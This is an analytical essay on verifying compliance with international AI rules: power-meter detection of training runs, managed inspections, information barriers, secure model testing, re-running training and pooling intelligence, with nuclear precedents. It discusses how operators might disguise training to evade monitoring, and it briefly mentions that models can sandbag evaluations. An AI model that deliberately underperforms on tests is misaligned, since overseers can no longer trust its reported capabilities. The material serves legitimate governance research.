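Once inspectors have counted the chips, they still have to find out what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three use equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The others are protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A full version of any layer could in principle verify compliance by itself. But the equipment needs substantial research before it could withstand a determined state, while whistleblower programmes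 and interviews could begin much sooner. Nobody knows how well these would work if only a few loyal employees were aware of a violation.

Scher and Thiergart are similarly cautious. They write that most of the methods they survey need years of development, but that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. For example, inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips keep fast links among themselves but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange in a big training run. To enforce this, inspectors would need access to the building and some changes to the equipment, but they would not have to read any code.

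### Recognising training from electrical power

A power meter can sit on a cable outside the chip, where the operator's software cannot change the reading. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, roughly once a second, so their power use rises and falls together. Chips used for inference, which means answering users' requests, have no such common rhythm.

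Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of a single Nvidia H200. They recorded 17 AI models in training and inference, along with 25 non-AI tasks. From five seconds of current, their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, reached about 98 per cent accuracy with the chip's built-in sensors. But the operator controls the software that reads those sensors, so a foreign government could rely on the readings only if they were tamper-proof.

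Putting one meter on the power supply to a whole data centre would be far less intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this on simulated power records. Their program searched five-minute stretches of each record for the rhythm of training and tracked that rhythm as it drifted. It detected at least 96 per cent of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them, with false alarms in 1 per cent of stretches without a large training run. The meter must take at least two readings a second, so an ordinary billing meter, which may record only every 15 or 30 minutes, would be too slow.

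A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce about three false alarms a day at a compliant data centre, because a day contains 288 five-minute stretches. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the evidence from successive stretches, which cut false alarms to three in 2,000 simulated days.

The simulation is the main weakness. Its model of training is based on published measurements, but the researchers built the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against real records. The program also detects training by its rhythm, which other work can produce, so a data centre processing a large batch of stored requests might look as if it were training.

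*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used real measurements to test whether a program could detect work that a chip's operator had not declared. The data were 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 running a small language model of 168 million parameters (frontier models have hundreds of billions or more). The program learned only from recordings of the declared work, which was inference and idling. It then monitored a test day with 188 complete episodes of undeclared training, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, and detected all of them with a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

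The program raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work. But the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, so the test included less than half an hour of actual inference in which a false alarm could occur. If one alarm every 8.8 hours were typical, 10,000 separately metered chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would need a way to combine the alarms before they could investigate any.

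An alarm also means only that the work was undeclared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but does not prove a violation. The method depends on recordings of everything the operator is allowed to do. When he left out one declared part of inference, the reading of users' prompts, the program flagged all of that work as suspicious. When he used short recordings from a single day, it flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. Inspectors would therefore have to witness the recordings, repeat them over several days, and regularly test the monitor on work they know to be training. A company that serves many models to millions of users would have far more to record.

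In these studies, detection generally gets worse when the operator disguises the work, although disguise tends to make training slower or more expensive.

Power is a much poorer guide to the amount of computing, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). On an Nvidia A100, an older chip, the energy per operation varied by a factor of about 25 across number formats and types of data, and by a factor of two within a single format. An inspector who sees only total energy use cannot tell a moderate amount of energy-intensive work from a larger amount of work that uses less energy per operation. In the worst case, an inspector could not use the power record to rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of what the chip could have done at full speed in its declared format. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because other formats are faster.

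This bound is deliberately pessimistic, and the most hidden work the researchers demonstrated was smaller, at least 41 per cent. But if the 116 per cent bound also held for the 10,000 H100s in the example above, the meter alone could not rule out a secret run of 10²⁶ operations in the same 100 days. The bound falls to 5.9 per cent if inspectors can also re-run the declared work and impose the tightest restrictions the researchers considered.

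So far the physical experiments have covered only single chips, and a few researchers did much of the work. Baker co-wrote the RAND survey, as well as both papers with Kimpson and Graham, and Kulp worked on the survey and the H200 measurements. An independent test at a working data centre would be more useful than another single-chip result. It would need the operator's consent, as would any permanent meter. A host government could perhaps require a meter where the site connects to the grid, but a partner government cannot install one abroad by itself.

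### What compute figures leave out

MIRI calls training compute a "useful, though imperfect" proxy for a model's capabilities. Two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in capability because one was trained on better data or with a better method. Testers have to try the model itself to find out whether it can write working attack code or help someone make a pathogen.

Measuring compute reveals even less about a model's safety. A developer can make a model more likely to refuse dangerous requests, or remove its refusals, with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. In the Medicare case, a meter at OpenAI's data centre might have shown that a model was in training on 18 June. OpenAI was not hiding the training, and Australia instead needed to know what the agent was doing on its server.

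Small-scale use can also go undetected. Baker and colleagues point out that power sensors have margins of error large enough to conceal a small deployment. If someone stole a model's weights and ran a few copies, they would use too few chips for compute accounting to detect, even if the model was capable of serious harm.

Monitoring gets harder over time because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If that compute halved every year, for example, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ after three years. A developer could train it in 289 days on 1,250 H100s, which draw little more than 1 MW, well below the size that satellites reliably find. To keep covering the same capability, governments would have to lower the limit to an eighth of its original level and then monitor many more sites. They would also have to know how fast algorithms were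 improving. Much of that information is inside the companies, and Anthropic redacted this kind of detail from METR's assessment in October.

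## Checking a developer without taking its secrets

A developer's models, logs and training records contain the evidence that chip counts leave out, but they also contain its most valuable secrets. Inspectors have to see enough of this material to catch cheating, but not so much that the developer or its government regrets letting them in.

### Two limits on access

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model this problem with two states. One could secretly build weapons, and the other wants to check that it is not doing so. As the first state opens up, the chance of detecting cheating (τ) rises, but the monitoring state may also learn other things, such as how to attack a base. An agreement has to meet two conditions:

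1. Transparency: τ must be high enough that cheating does not pay.
2. Security: τ must be low enough that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned.

Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the first condition is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in one period, G is how much better off success would leave the cheating state than punishment would, and k is the cost of the attempt. S is the reward for complying, which the cheating state loses if the other state finds out. That happens if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons are then obvious, or if it fails and monitoring catches it.

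Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.2, G is 40, k is 2 and S is 10. The right-hand side is then 6. For the cheat to expect to lose at least that much, τ must be at least 50 per cent. If the security condition allows at most 40 per cent, no level of access satisfies both states, although both would gain from an agreement. A technical measure can help by revealing fewer secrets for the same chance of detection. If it raises that limit to 70 per cent, any level between 50 and 70 per cent satisfies both.

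American and Soviet negotiators found such a measure in the 1980s. In talks on intermediate-range missiles that began in 1980, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. In the second round of talks, the Americans proposed access to a single missile factory and a sensor at its exit. The sensor would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the details of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but the two countries signed the INF Treaty in 1987. According to Coe and Vaynman, another reason for the agreement was that Soviet leaders had concluded that their military opposed inspections mainly to hide its own waste and incompetence.

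The trade-off between checking a developer and protecting its secrets is worst when the evidence is stored alongside other secrets, as in the developer's training logs. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that later inspections expose less.

Chinese and Western researchers have begun working together to classify the possible measures. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of verification, which they treat as complementary. In oversight-based verification, people examine a developer's work. In proof-based verification, the developer supplies evidence that others check by calculation. In infrastructure-based verification, equipment in the data centre records what happens there.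 Many schemes would combine these. Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding some that both the United States and China accept will take more research and testing.

### Inspectors on the premises

Managed access is the main form of oversight by people, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for it. If one member suspects another of cheating, it can request a "challenge inspection" of any site. The host must admit the inspectors within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. Before they enter, it may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can restrict sample analysis to checking whether the chemicals listed in the convention are present. It can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. If the host keeps inspectors out of a room, it must make every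 reasonable effort to show in some other way that nothing prohibited is happening there.

A developer could adopt most of this. For example, it could hide unrelated code and let the inspectors pick which training runs to examine. The duty to offer an alternative is especially useful because the developer could not end the discussion by declaring something secret.

No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the strictest version remains untested. Britain and Norway tried out managed access at a mock nuclear weapons laboratory in Norway in June 2009 and reported the results to the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010). Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played a country dismantling one, and Britain played an inspecting country that had none. They swapped roles partly to avoid leaking real weapons secrets, and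 they used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. The hosts took away the inspectors' phones and watches, gave them numbered notepads and read their notes. The hosts also took the measurements themselves while the inspectors watched.

Both teams were highly confident that they had met their obligations, despite many practical problems. The hosts had too few staff, and at times some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised. Seals peeled off painted walls. The hosts covered some of their tools, but the covers could also have hidden smuggled material. The teams had to renegotiate details that both had considered settled. Hauck and Russell's *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (2016) describes a similar exercise that the United States and Britain ran in 2010 and 2011. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying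 Warhead Dismantlement*, that exercise showed how easily the participants' confidence in the process can be disrupted.

Managed access needs no new technology and mainly requires staff and time. Governments still have to trust the inspectors' discretion and judgement. METR's embedded evaluators at Anthropic already work in a similar way, though for a nonprofit and on the company's terms. China has no equivalent. The technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer AI services to the public. But no current rule gives an independent outsider continuing access while a company develops a model. Foreign inspectors would therefore need a new Chinese rule or a treaty.

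### Answers in red and green

During the same exercise, Britain and Norway tested an information barrier. Its detector measured the energies of the gamma rays coming from a sealed container. An electronic unit compared them with those of the declared material, showed a green light if they matched and a red one if not, and deleted the measurements. The inspectors never saw the readings, which could have revealed something about the design of a real weapon. They used the barrier four times and got a green light each time.

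A green light meant that the container held the declared material, but nobody could prove that the object inside was the declared bomb. The two governments called this the "initialisation problem". The hosts supplied documents about the bomb's history, which helped but did not prove it. Governments would have the same difficulty with AI, because a successful test of a file does not show that customers are using that file.

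An information barrier is also limited to checking what the host has declared. The British and Norwegian device could not test for a minimum mass of plutonium unless the host had stated one. If a developer declares only that a training run stayed below 10²⁶ operations, a barrier can check only that claim. It might process chip counts and power readings but show only whether the run stayed below the limit.

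Even yes-or-no answers reveal secrets if a government can ask enough questions. An official who can choose a new threshold for each question can halve the range of possible values with every answer, so 20 answers can identify one value among a million. Norway and the United Kingdom noticed that harmless answers could become sensitive in combination. They suggested that the host agree to requests only in principle until it has seen them all. In joint monitoring, the governments would have to agree on a single list of questions. Otherwise a dozen of them could each ask a harmless question and combine the answers.

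The prototype was fairly cheap, light and battery-powered, but in 2010 the two governments did not consider it ready for real inspections. They also found that each added function made it more complex. No treaty has yet used such a device to verify that a country has dismantled a warhead. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, a group of countries with and without nuclear weapons, later held an exercise. Its *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* reports that participants concluded that barriers and inspection procedures should make multilateral monitoring possible, though tough challenges remain.

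### Who builds the measuring device

Inspectors who see only a coloured light have little reason to trust it if the host built the device, because the host could have rigged it to turn green every time. If the inspectors built it, the host may fear hidden recording equipment, like the antennas that American operatives reportedly put in the relay stations in Iraq.

Britain and Norway designed the device together, and each built a prototype. They used standard commercial parts so that engineers could easily spot unauthorised changes. Norway was a full partner despite having no nuclear weapons, and the British found that the Norwegians challenged long-standing opinions. A country without a frontier developer could contribute to AI monitoring in the same way if it had suitable engineers. Without them, it would have to take its partners' word that the device was sound.

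Inspectors can also choose a device at random. Suppose the host delivers ten devices that are meant to be identical, and the inspectors pick one to use and take the other nine home to dismantle. If the host has rigged only one device, there is a 10 per cent chance that the inspectors use it and find nothing wrong with the others. If the host has rigged two or more, the inspectors will dismantle at least one of them. This assumes that taking a device apart reveals any tampering.

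Dismantling the device actually used is harder, because it may still contain the host's secrets. In the British and Norwegian design, inspectors could ask the host to replace any module before the measurement, and could then examine the one it removed. After the measurement, they could examine every module except the one that had processed the data, which is the one a cheat would have most reason to rig. The teams in the exercise only pretended to authenticate their equipment, so the exercise provides little evidence of how well these checks would work against a government determined to cheat.

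Advanced AI chips are even harder to check. Harack and colleagues write that nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip, and that the techniques that might do so would destroy the chip. New security features would also take years to reach enough chips. They see more promise in separate devices, such as ones in networking equipment, because governments could make these jointly using older manufacturing technology. Such devices might take as little as several months of focused work, though the cost of installing them at scale is unknown.

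*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one such device. Its taps would capture an AI cluster's network traffic so that inspectors could later compare it with the work the operator had declared. The device is meant to work without a processor that both parties have to trust. So far it is only a schematic.

### Testing a secret model with secret questions

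When a safety institute tests a model through the developer's own interface, the developer can read the questions and could train the next model to pass. If the institute takes a copy of the model away, the developer risks losing the weights. Confidential computing could avoid both problems. It runs a program in a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read, and the processor signs a statement identifying the program.

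First, the developer and the testers inspect the program that will run the test. The developer then loads the model's weights in encrypted form, and the testers load their questions, also encrypted. The program decrypts both inside the protected area, runs the test, and releases only the results the parties have agreed on, such as the share of tasks the model solved. All this can happen on the developer's premises.

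Some leading AI chips already have the necessary features, so Harack and colleagues think that governments could introduce this method fairly quickly. But everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer and its protection of the keys inside. *OVIG* (2026), a study of how to verify training, calls hardware attestation (the processor's signed statement) an important but incomplete safeguard, because recent research has found remaining risks in the chips and the machines around them. Partner governments may also object that, because many of these chips come from Nvidia, they would be relying on one American company to help them check others.

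The developer also needs some protection from the testers. A secret test could contain questions designed to extract training methods instead of measuring a dangerous skill. Harack and colleagues propose "meta-evaluations", which would check that a private test does what its owner claims, but they concede that these may never be perfect. The model can also deliberately do badly on a test, which is known as sandbagging, and confidential computing would still accurately report the misleading score.

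### Re-running part of the training

Inspectors can check a developer's claim that it trained a model with certain data and methods by repeating some of the training and seeing whether they get the same result. To allow this, the developer has to save the weights at regular intervals during training and calculate a *hash* of each file, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. It sends the hashes to the governments and keeps the files. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from a hash, but the governments would notice if the developer later substituted different weights.

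After training, the inspectors pick random stretches of the run. For each one, the developer loads the starting weights, code and training data into a machine that both sides trust. The machine checks them against hashes the developer supplied earlier, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the next saved weights. The inspectors learn only whether the two match.

How many stretches the inspectors need to repeat depends on how much the developer has falsified. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and the inspectors repeat 50. If 100 are false, they have a more than 99 per cent chance of picking at least one false stretch. If only 10 are false, the chance falls to about 40 per cent, and they would have to repeat about 260 stretches to raise it to 95 per cent.

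Repeating 50 of a run's 1,000 stretches takes about 5 per cent of its compute. For a run that used 10,000 H100s for 100 days, that would mean using 500 similar chips for another 100 days, if the smaller cluster worked as efficiently. This would be expensive, but governments could afford it.

The results will rarely match exactly, because computers round numbers, and chips that do the same sums in a different order get slightly different answers. *OVIG* notes that the time-saving methods companies use in training make exact repetition difficult. Its method compares gradients, the adjustments that training makes to the weights, and allows for the normal variation that the researchers measured beforehand. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) likewise accepts small numerical differences when it repeats blocks of training or inference inside a protected processor. Inspectors have to set the tolerance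 carefully, since a wide one gives a cheating developer room to make small changes and a narrow one produces false alarms.

Finding a machine that both sides trust is largely a political problem. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and secure together, so that neither can read the other's data. Because it would have to process the weights and training data of several developers, it would attract spies even more than an inspectorate's files would. The parties would also have to agree on which country hosts it and what happens to the equipment if one of them leaves. Harack and colleagues list a realistic plan for such a centre as research still to be done.

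*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates methods of proving how a model was trained as needing more research and development. Some pilots have started. The hardware company Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a re-running system with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo has a commercial interest in promoting this work, and a rack is tiny compared with a frontier cluster. Another firm, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks verification devices and publishes the results, including failures. These published results should be more informative than the companies' own demonstrations.

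Re-running also checks only the training that the developer has declared. To find a secret run, inspectors would need a complete record of the cluster's traffic or some other way to account for all the chips.

### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptography could in principle remove the need for a trusted machine. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, a developer can show that a calculation produced a certain result without revealing the data that went into it. For instance, the developer could prove that a model with a particular hash answered 80 per cent of the questions on a particular test correctly. The proof can be a small file that each government checks on its own computer. This would suit joint monitoring because Australia could check the same evidence as the United States without US help.

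The obstacle is that producing a zero-knowledge proof takes far more computing than the calculation itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports the researcher Yonadav Shavit's view that they are too inefficient for large training runs, which is why he proposed re-running work on a neutral cluster instead. For now, proofs look more practical for small calculations. Hashes are already quick to compute and reliable, and most of the other methods use them.

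Governments that accept a proof still have to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it. They also have to establish that the calculation was about the right model, because even a flawless proof is worthless if it is about a model the company never uses.

### Following one claim

Suppose an American developer claims that a model was tested for cyber capability before release, and Britain, Australia and the United States want to check the claim together. At present they might have only the developer's report. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

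The governments first have to agree what the claim means. They must decide which tests count, how many attempts the model gets, what tools it can use and whether its safeguards are off. They also need to decide whether "release" includes use inside the company. Without these details, a developer could truthfully make the claim after a ten-minute test.

The developer then sends the hash of the model's weights to all three governments on the same day. British testers prepare secret hacking tasks and run them on the developer's premises inside a protected processor. Afterwards the processor signs a statement containing the date, the hash and the agreed results.

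After launch, the governments have to confirm that customers are getting the tested model. Amodo gives a very similar claim as an example of what verification should cover. A network tap could record some of the traffic between the model and its users. A trusted machine would then run a random sample of the recorded requests through the tested weights and compare the answers with the recorded ones, allowing for small numerical differences. It would report only whether they matched, so the inspectors would not read anyone's conversations.

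| | Learns | Does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, which wrote the tasks | Detailed scores, the test date, and whether the model on sale matches | Weights, training methods, users' requests |
| Australia | An agreed summary of the scores, the test date, and whether the model on sale matches | The British tasks, weights, training methods, users' requests |
| United States, the home government | The same as Australia, plus anything it obtains from the company under its own laws | The British tasks |
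| The developer | The agreed summary of the scores | The British tasks |

Australia has to trust that Britain wrote good tasks, but not that the developer's account is true. It could contribute tasks of its own, or ask another country's testers to review the British ones.

Safety institutes could already define the claim, collect the hash and run a simpler form of the test through the developer's ordinary interface. Methods for checking the model on sale are much less mature. Harack and colleagues judge that governments cannot yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Their estimate rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technology, but it also assumes that governments have the political will.

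If every check succeeds, the three governments know that the model now on sale is the one that was tested. The checks would succeed even if the model had failed every safety threshold. Australia and the United States know the result only because the parties agreed to share a summary. The checks would also still succeed if the company later gave the model better hacking tools, since tools do not change the weights or the hash. Even slight retraining changes the hash, so the governments would have to decide which updates need a new test.

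## Combining evidence from several governments

Governments that monitor a developer by different methods will each hold part of the evidence. One may have tested the model, another may have a satellite picture of an unexplained building, and a third may have intercepted a message about what the building is for. Together, this evidence might justify an inspection or even an accusation. But the government that intercepted the message may want to keep the interception secret.

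### Proof that a government cannot show

Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) describes a "disclosure dilemma", which a government faces when showing its evidence would bring both an "incrimination benefit" and an "adaptation cost". The benefit might be penalties against a rival, and the cost arises because others would change their behaviour in ways that hurt the government. The government has no dilemma if it expects only the benefit, in which case it publishes, or only the cost, in which case it stays silent.

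Monitored parties can adapt quickly once evidence is released. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs that alerted Serbian leaders, who could then destroy mass graves and scatter the evidence.

Company secrets create the same dilemma. In a trade dispute with the European Union, South Korea refused to reveal its shipbuilders' costs because competitors could use them. The EU could not tell whether South Korea was protecting its firms or hiding a violation. If the United States refused to share OpenAI's training records on the same grounds, its partners could not tell whether it was protecting OpenAI or hiding a violation.

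Publishing a conclusion without its source often doesn't work for a government, as Carnegie and Carson explain in a 2018 draft of the book's theory chapter. Other governments may need the missing details before they can act, and they know that the accuser usually has an interest in the outcome. Showing everything to close allies doesn't solve the problem either. In the IAEA, for example, the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia.

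Carnegie and Carson's solution is an international organisation that can keep secrets. A government gives the evidence to a few of the organisation's officials, who store it securely. The organisation's experts compare it with other sources and, if they have the power, send inspectors. The organisation then announces its conclusions and any new evidence it has gathered, but keeps the original evidence secret.

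This works only if governments trust the organisation to keep secrets and make sound technical judgements, though its secrecy need not be perfect. One official told Carnegie and Carson that members expected a few governments to break into some of his organisation's systems, but the systems still kept most other governments out.

The IAEA is one of the main tests of Carnegie and Carson's (2020) theory. Their chapter *Nuclear Proliferation* combines new data on the intelligence that governments gave the agency with all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They find that when the IAEA improved its protection of intelligence, members shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The increase in sharing fits the theory well. The fall in suspected facilities is harder to interpret, because the IAEA's reforms followed the end of the Cold War and the 1991 discovery of Iraq's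 secret programme, which both gave governments other reasons to change their behaviour. Some governments may also just have become better at hiding facilities.

Protection also doesn't make a government share evidence against itself or its friends, and outsiders seldom know what it has held back. This seriously limits AI monitoring, because the United States knows the most about American developers and has little to gain from incriminating them.

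Governments may also keep quiet about violations to protect the rules. Carnegie and Carson's *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* argues that publicising violations can weaken a set of rules by showing how common cheating is and how much of a threat it poses. If monitors announced that two developers had broken a training limit, a third might decide that complying had become too risky.

### North Korea, 1992–93

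*International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) points out that national intelligence services are better than international inspectors at finding the first sign of secret activity. But inspectors have the legitimacy to visit a site and confirm or disprove the suspicion.

The first signs in North Korea came from American satellites, which spotted the foundations of a new reactor in 1980, according to Brookings (2016). Later that decade, they also photographed a plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. The rest of the world learned of the plant only in 1989, when South Korea leaked the American data, according to Nautilus Institute's *Policy Forum 10-055*.

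Some American analysts doubted that the building was a plutonium plant, because it had windows and seemed to lack the thick concrete walls that normally contain radiation. Others thought it was a decoy because it was too obvious. David Albright, a physicist who studies nuclear proliferation, described the dispute in a talk he gave with Wolfsthal in 2000. In 1991 North Korean officials told a visiting IAEA delegation about the plant, and regular inspections began the following year.

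North Korea declared it had separated only about 100 grams of plutonium. The inspectors took samples of the plutonium, the waste and the dust on surfaces inside the plant. Plutonium contains several isotopes, whose proportions depend on how long the fuel was in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same batch should match, but these did not. Albright compared the result to finding one red glove and one yellow one, which meant the mate of each must be somewhere else. By early 1993 the IAEA was convinced that North Korea had separated more than it admitted, perhaps enough for one or two bombs.

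The samples could not show where the missing waste was, but American satellite pictures suggested two hiding places. At one, North Korea had dug trenches in the winter of 1991–92 between the plutonium plant and a nearby building.

The IAEA asked to visit this building. North Korean officials instead drove the inspectors to a coal plant and refused to take them any further, but relented after a weekend. The inspectors had to leave their equipment at a checkpoint. They had been told the building had two storeys, but they found what looked like a one-storey military store with freshly moved earth piled around it. They left disagreeing about whether it held nuclear waste.

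In February 1993 the IAEA formally demanded special inspections of both sites and showed the American pictures to its governing board. North Korea refused, complaining that the agency was using intelligence from a hostile state. In March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

That complaint did not apply to the samples, because the IAEA's own inspectors had collected them inside a declared plant. North Korea could dispute what the samples meant but could hardly blame the CIA for them. The samples therefore made the IAEA's case much stronger than the pictures alone would have. Even so, the IAEA never got into the two sites to carry out the special inspections.

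### Iran

The case against Iran relied more heavily on secret intelligence. From 2005 the United States and other countries gave the IAEA documents that appeared to describe research on nuclear weapons. By November 2011, when the agency published its assessment, more than ten member states had contributed information. The IAEA compared their material with interviews, its own inspections, Iran's statements and records of Iranian purchases.

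This kind of evidence is hard to authenticate. Hibbs (2012) explains in *Intel Inside* that, to protect its methods, a government may degrade a photograph before handing it over, which makes the photograph harder to check. The IAEA may also be unable to question a spy, though it can question the managers of a public database.

Iran said from 2008 that the intelligence was false and compared it to the American claims about Iraq in 2002, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2011), a research institute. Iran also had trouble contesting the details because, as the IAEA reported in May 2008, the agency had received much of the material only in electronic form and was not free to give Iran copies. Such a restriction would make it hard for an innocent government to rebut the evidence, and could also give a guilty one an excuse. If an AI monitoring body cannot show a developer the original evidence,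 it should at least describe the suspected activity precisely enough for the developer to answer.

Russia also objected. Its diplomats called the IAEA's approach "intelligence-driven", and Hibbs thought they feared that bad information would give the United States a pretext to interfere in countries friendly to Russia.

Another weakness of the system is that even if an inspectorate keeps a document secret, the government that supplied it can still publish it to influence negotiations. In late 2012, officials from a country critical of Iran gave the Associated Press a graph that seemed to come from Iranian weapons calculations. Hibbs believed the IAEA had probably already seen the graph and debated whether it was genuine.

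The IAEA has also rejected intelligence from powerful members. In 2003 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, concluded that evidence of a revived Iraqi nuclear programme was not genuine. That decision is one of the best reasons to believe that the agency does more than repeat what governments tell it.

The IAEA may have underestimated Iran's nuclear weapons work even though more than ten governments gave it information. In December 2015 it concluded that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills. In 2018 Israel seized an Iranian archive. Using that archive, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2019), a Washington think tank that opposed the 2015 nuclear deal, argues that by 2003 Iran had designed a weapon and planned to produce five warheads. Both Israel and FDD had an interest in presenting the programme as advanced.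 If they are right, the IAEA and the governments that informed it missed an important part of the programme.

### The test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's network for monitoring nuclear tests already operates provisionally, according to the treaty's organisation (CTBTO, 2025). The treaty is not yet in force, because some of the countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so.

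About 90 per cent of the CTBTO's 337 planned monitoring facilities are working, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. They detect shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. A data centre in Vienna analyses the measurements and sends members both the raw data and its results. Each member makes the final judgement about whether a country has tested a nuclear bomb.

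This largely avoids the disclosure dilemma, since everyone knows where the stations are and what they measure. A suspect can examine the same data as its accusers. Members can also check the data centre's analysis, whereas at the IAEA they have to trust the director general's judgement.

Equal access does not give every country an equal ability to use the data, because a country without trained analysts still depends on someone else's opinion. CTBTO (2023) reported that about a quarter of the countries that had signed the treaty lacked a secure account, a national data centre or both. The organisation started a programme to help them in 2022, which was still running in 2025, according to CTBTO (2026).

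Governments could copy this model for some evidence about AI. A group could buy commercial satellite pictures of data centres and send every member the originals. It could also send them public planning records or test results for models that anyone can download. It could not circulate OpenAI's training logs so widely, because they may contain trade secrets and hacking methods.

A nuclear explosion also sends shock waves to stations in other countries whether or not the tester agrees, but most of the evidence about how a company trains a model never leaves its buildings. An AI monitoring group would therefore probably need both systems, with open data for everyone and a small staff to handle the rest confidentially.

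### How much pooling improves detection

Simple probability shows what a group gains from sharing and what it loses when a member withholds. All the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose three governments watch a developer, and each has a 0.4 chance of detecting a violation. If they detect it independently and pool everything, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.6³ = 0.784.

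If one government withholds what it knows, the chance of detecting the violation falls to 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If all three rely on the same source, the chance is only 0.4, because they either all see the violation or all miss it.

Pooling evidence can also increase false alarms. Suppose each of three governments independently has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm when the developer has done nothing wrong. If the group acts on any single alarm, its chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 per cent. Requiring two of the three governments to agree cuts this to 0.7 per cent, but the group then misses most violations.

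| Arrangement (illustrative figures) | Detects a violation | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent governments, act on any alarm | 78.4% | 14.3% |
| One withholds, act on any alarm | 64.0% | 9.8% |
| All rely on one source | 40.0% | 5.0% |
| Three independent governments, two must agree | 35.2% | 0.7% |

The group can also trust an alarm less when violations are rare. If a developer breaks the rules in 2 per cent of the periods under review, only about one in ten alarms is genuine when any single government can raise one. When two must agree, about half are genuine, which would still be a weak basis for sanctions.

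Whether these detection rates are enough depends on what a developer can gain by cheating. Let p be the detection probability, G the gain if the developer gets away with it, and L the loss if it is caught. Its expected gain from cheating is (1 − p)G − pL, which is negative when

p > G/(G + L).

With G = 3 and L = 2, the threshold is 0.6, so full pooling deters cheating, and pooling with one member missing barely does. A single source does not deter it, and neither does requiring two of the three governments to agree. For the two-of-three rule to deter cheating, the group would have to raise the loss, L, from 2 to more than 5.5.

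The formula assumes that every detected violation is punished. If members act on only half the violations they detect, the probability that a violation is punished is 0.392 even with full pooling, so deterrence depends on the monitoring body's voting rules as well as its sensors.

A group can avoid much of the trade-off by using a low standard to start an inquiry and a high one to reach a finding. Suppose any alarm leads to an inspection, which confirms a real violation 90 per cent of the time and wrongly accuses an innocent developer 1 per cent of the time. The overall chance of detection is then 0.784 × 0.9, or about 71 per cent, which is still above the threshold, and the chance of a false accusation falls to about 0.14 per cent. However, an innocent developer faces an inspection in about one period in seven. The group would also fall below the threshold again if inspectors confirmed fewer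 than about 77 per cent of the real violations they inspected, and the visit to the North Korean military store shows how easily a host can spoil an inspection.

The example assumes that all three governments are equally able to detect a violation, which is unlikely for an American developer. If the United States had a 0.7 chance of detecting a violation and two partners had only 0.1 each, pooling all their evidence would give a combined chance of about 0.76. If the United States withheld its evidence, the partners' combined chance would be 0.19. Partners that depend so heavily on the home government need their own access to the developer.

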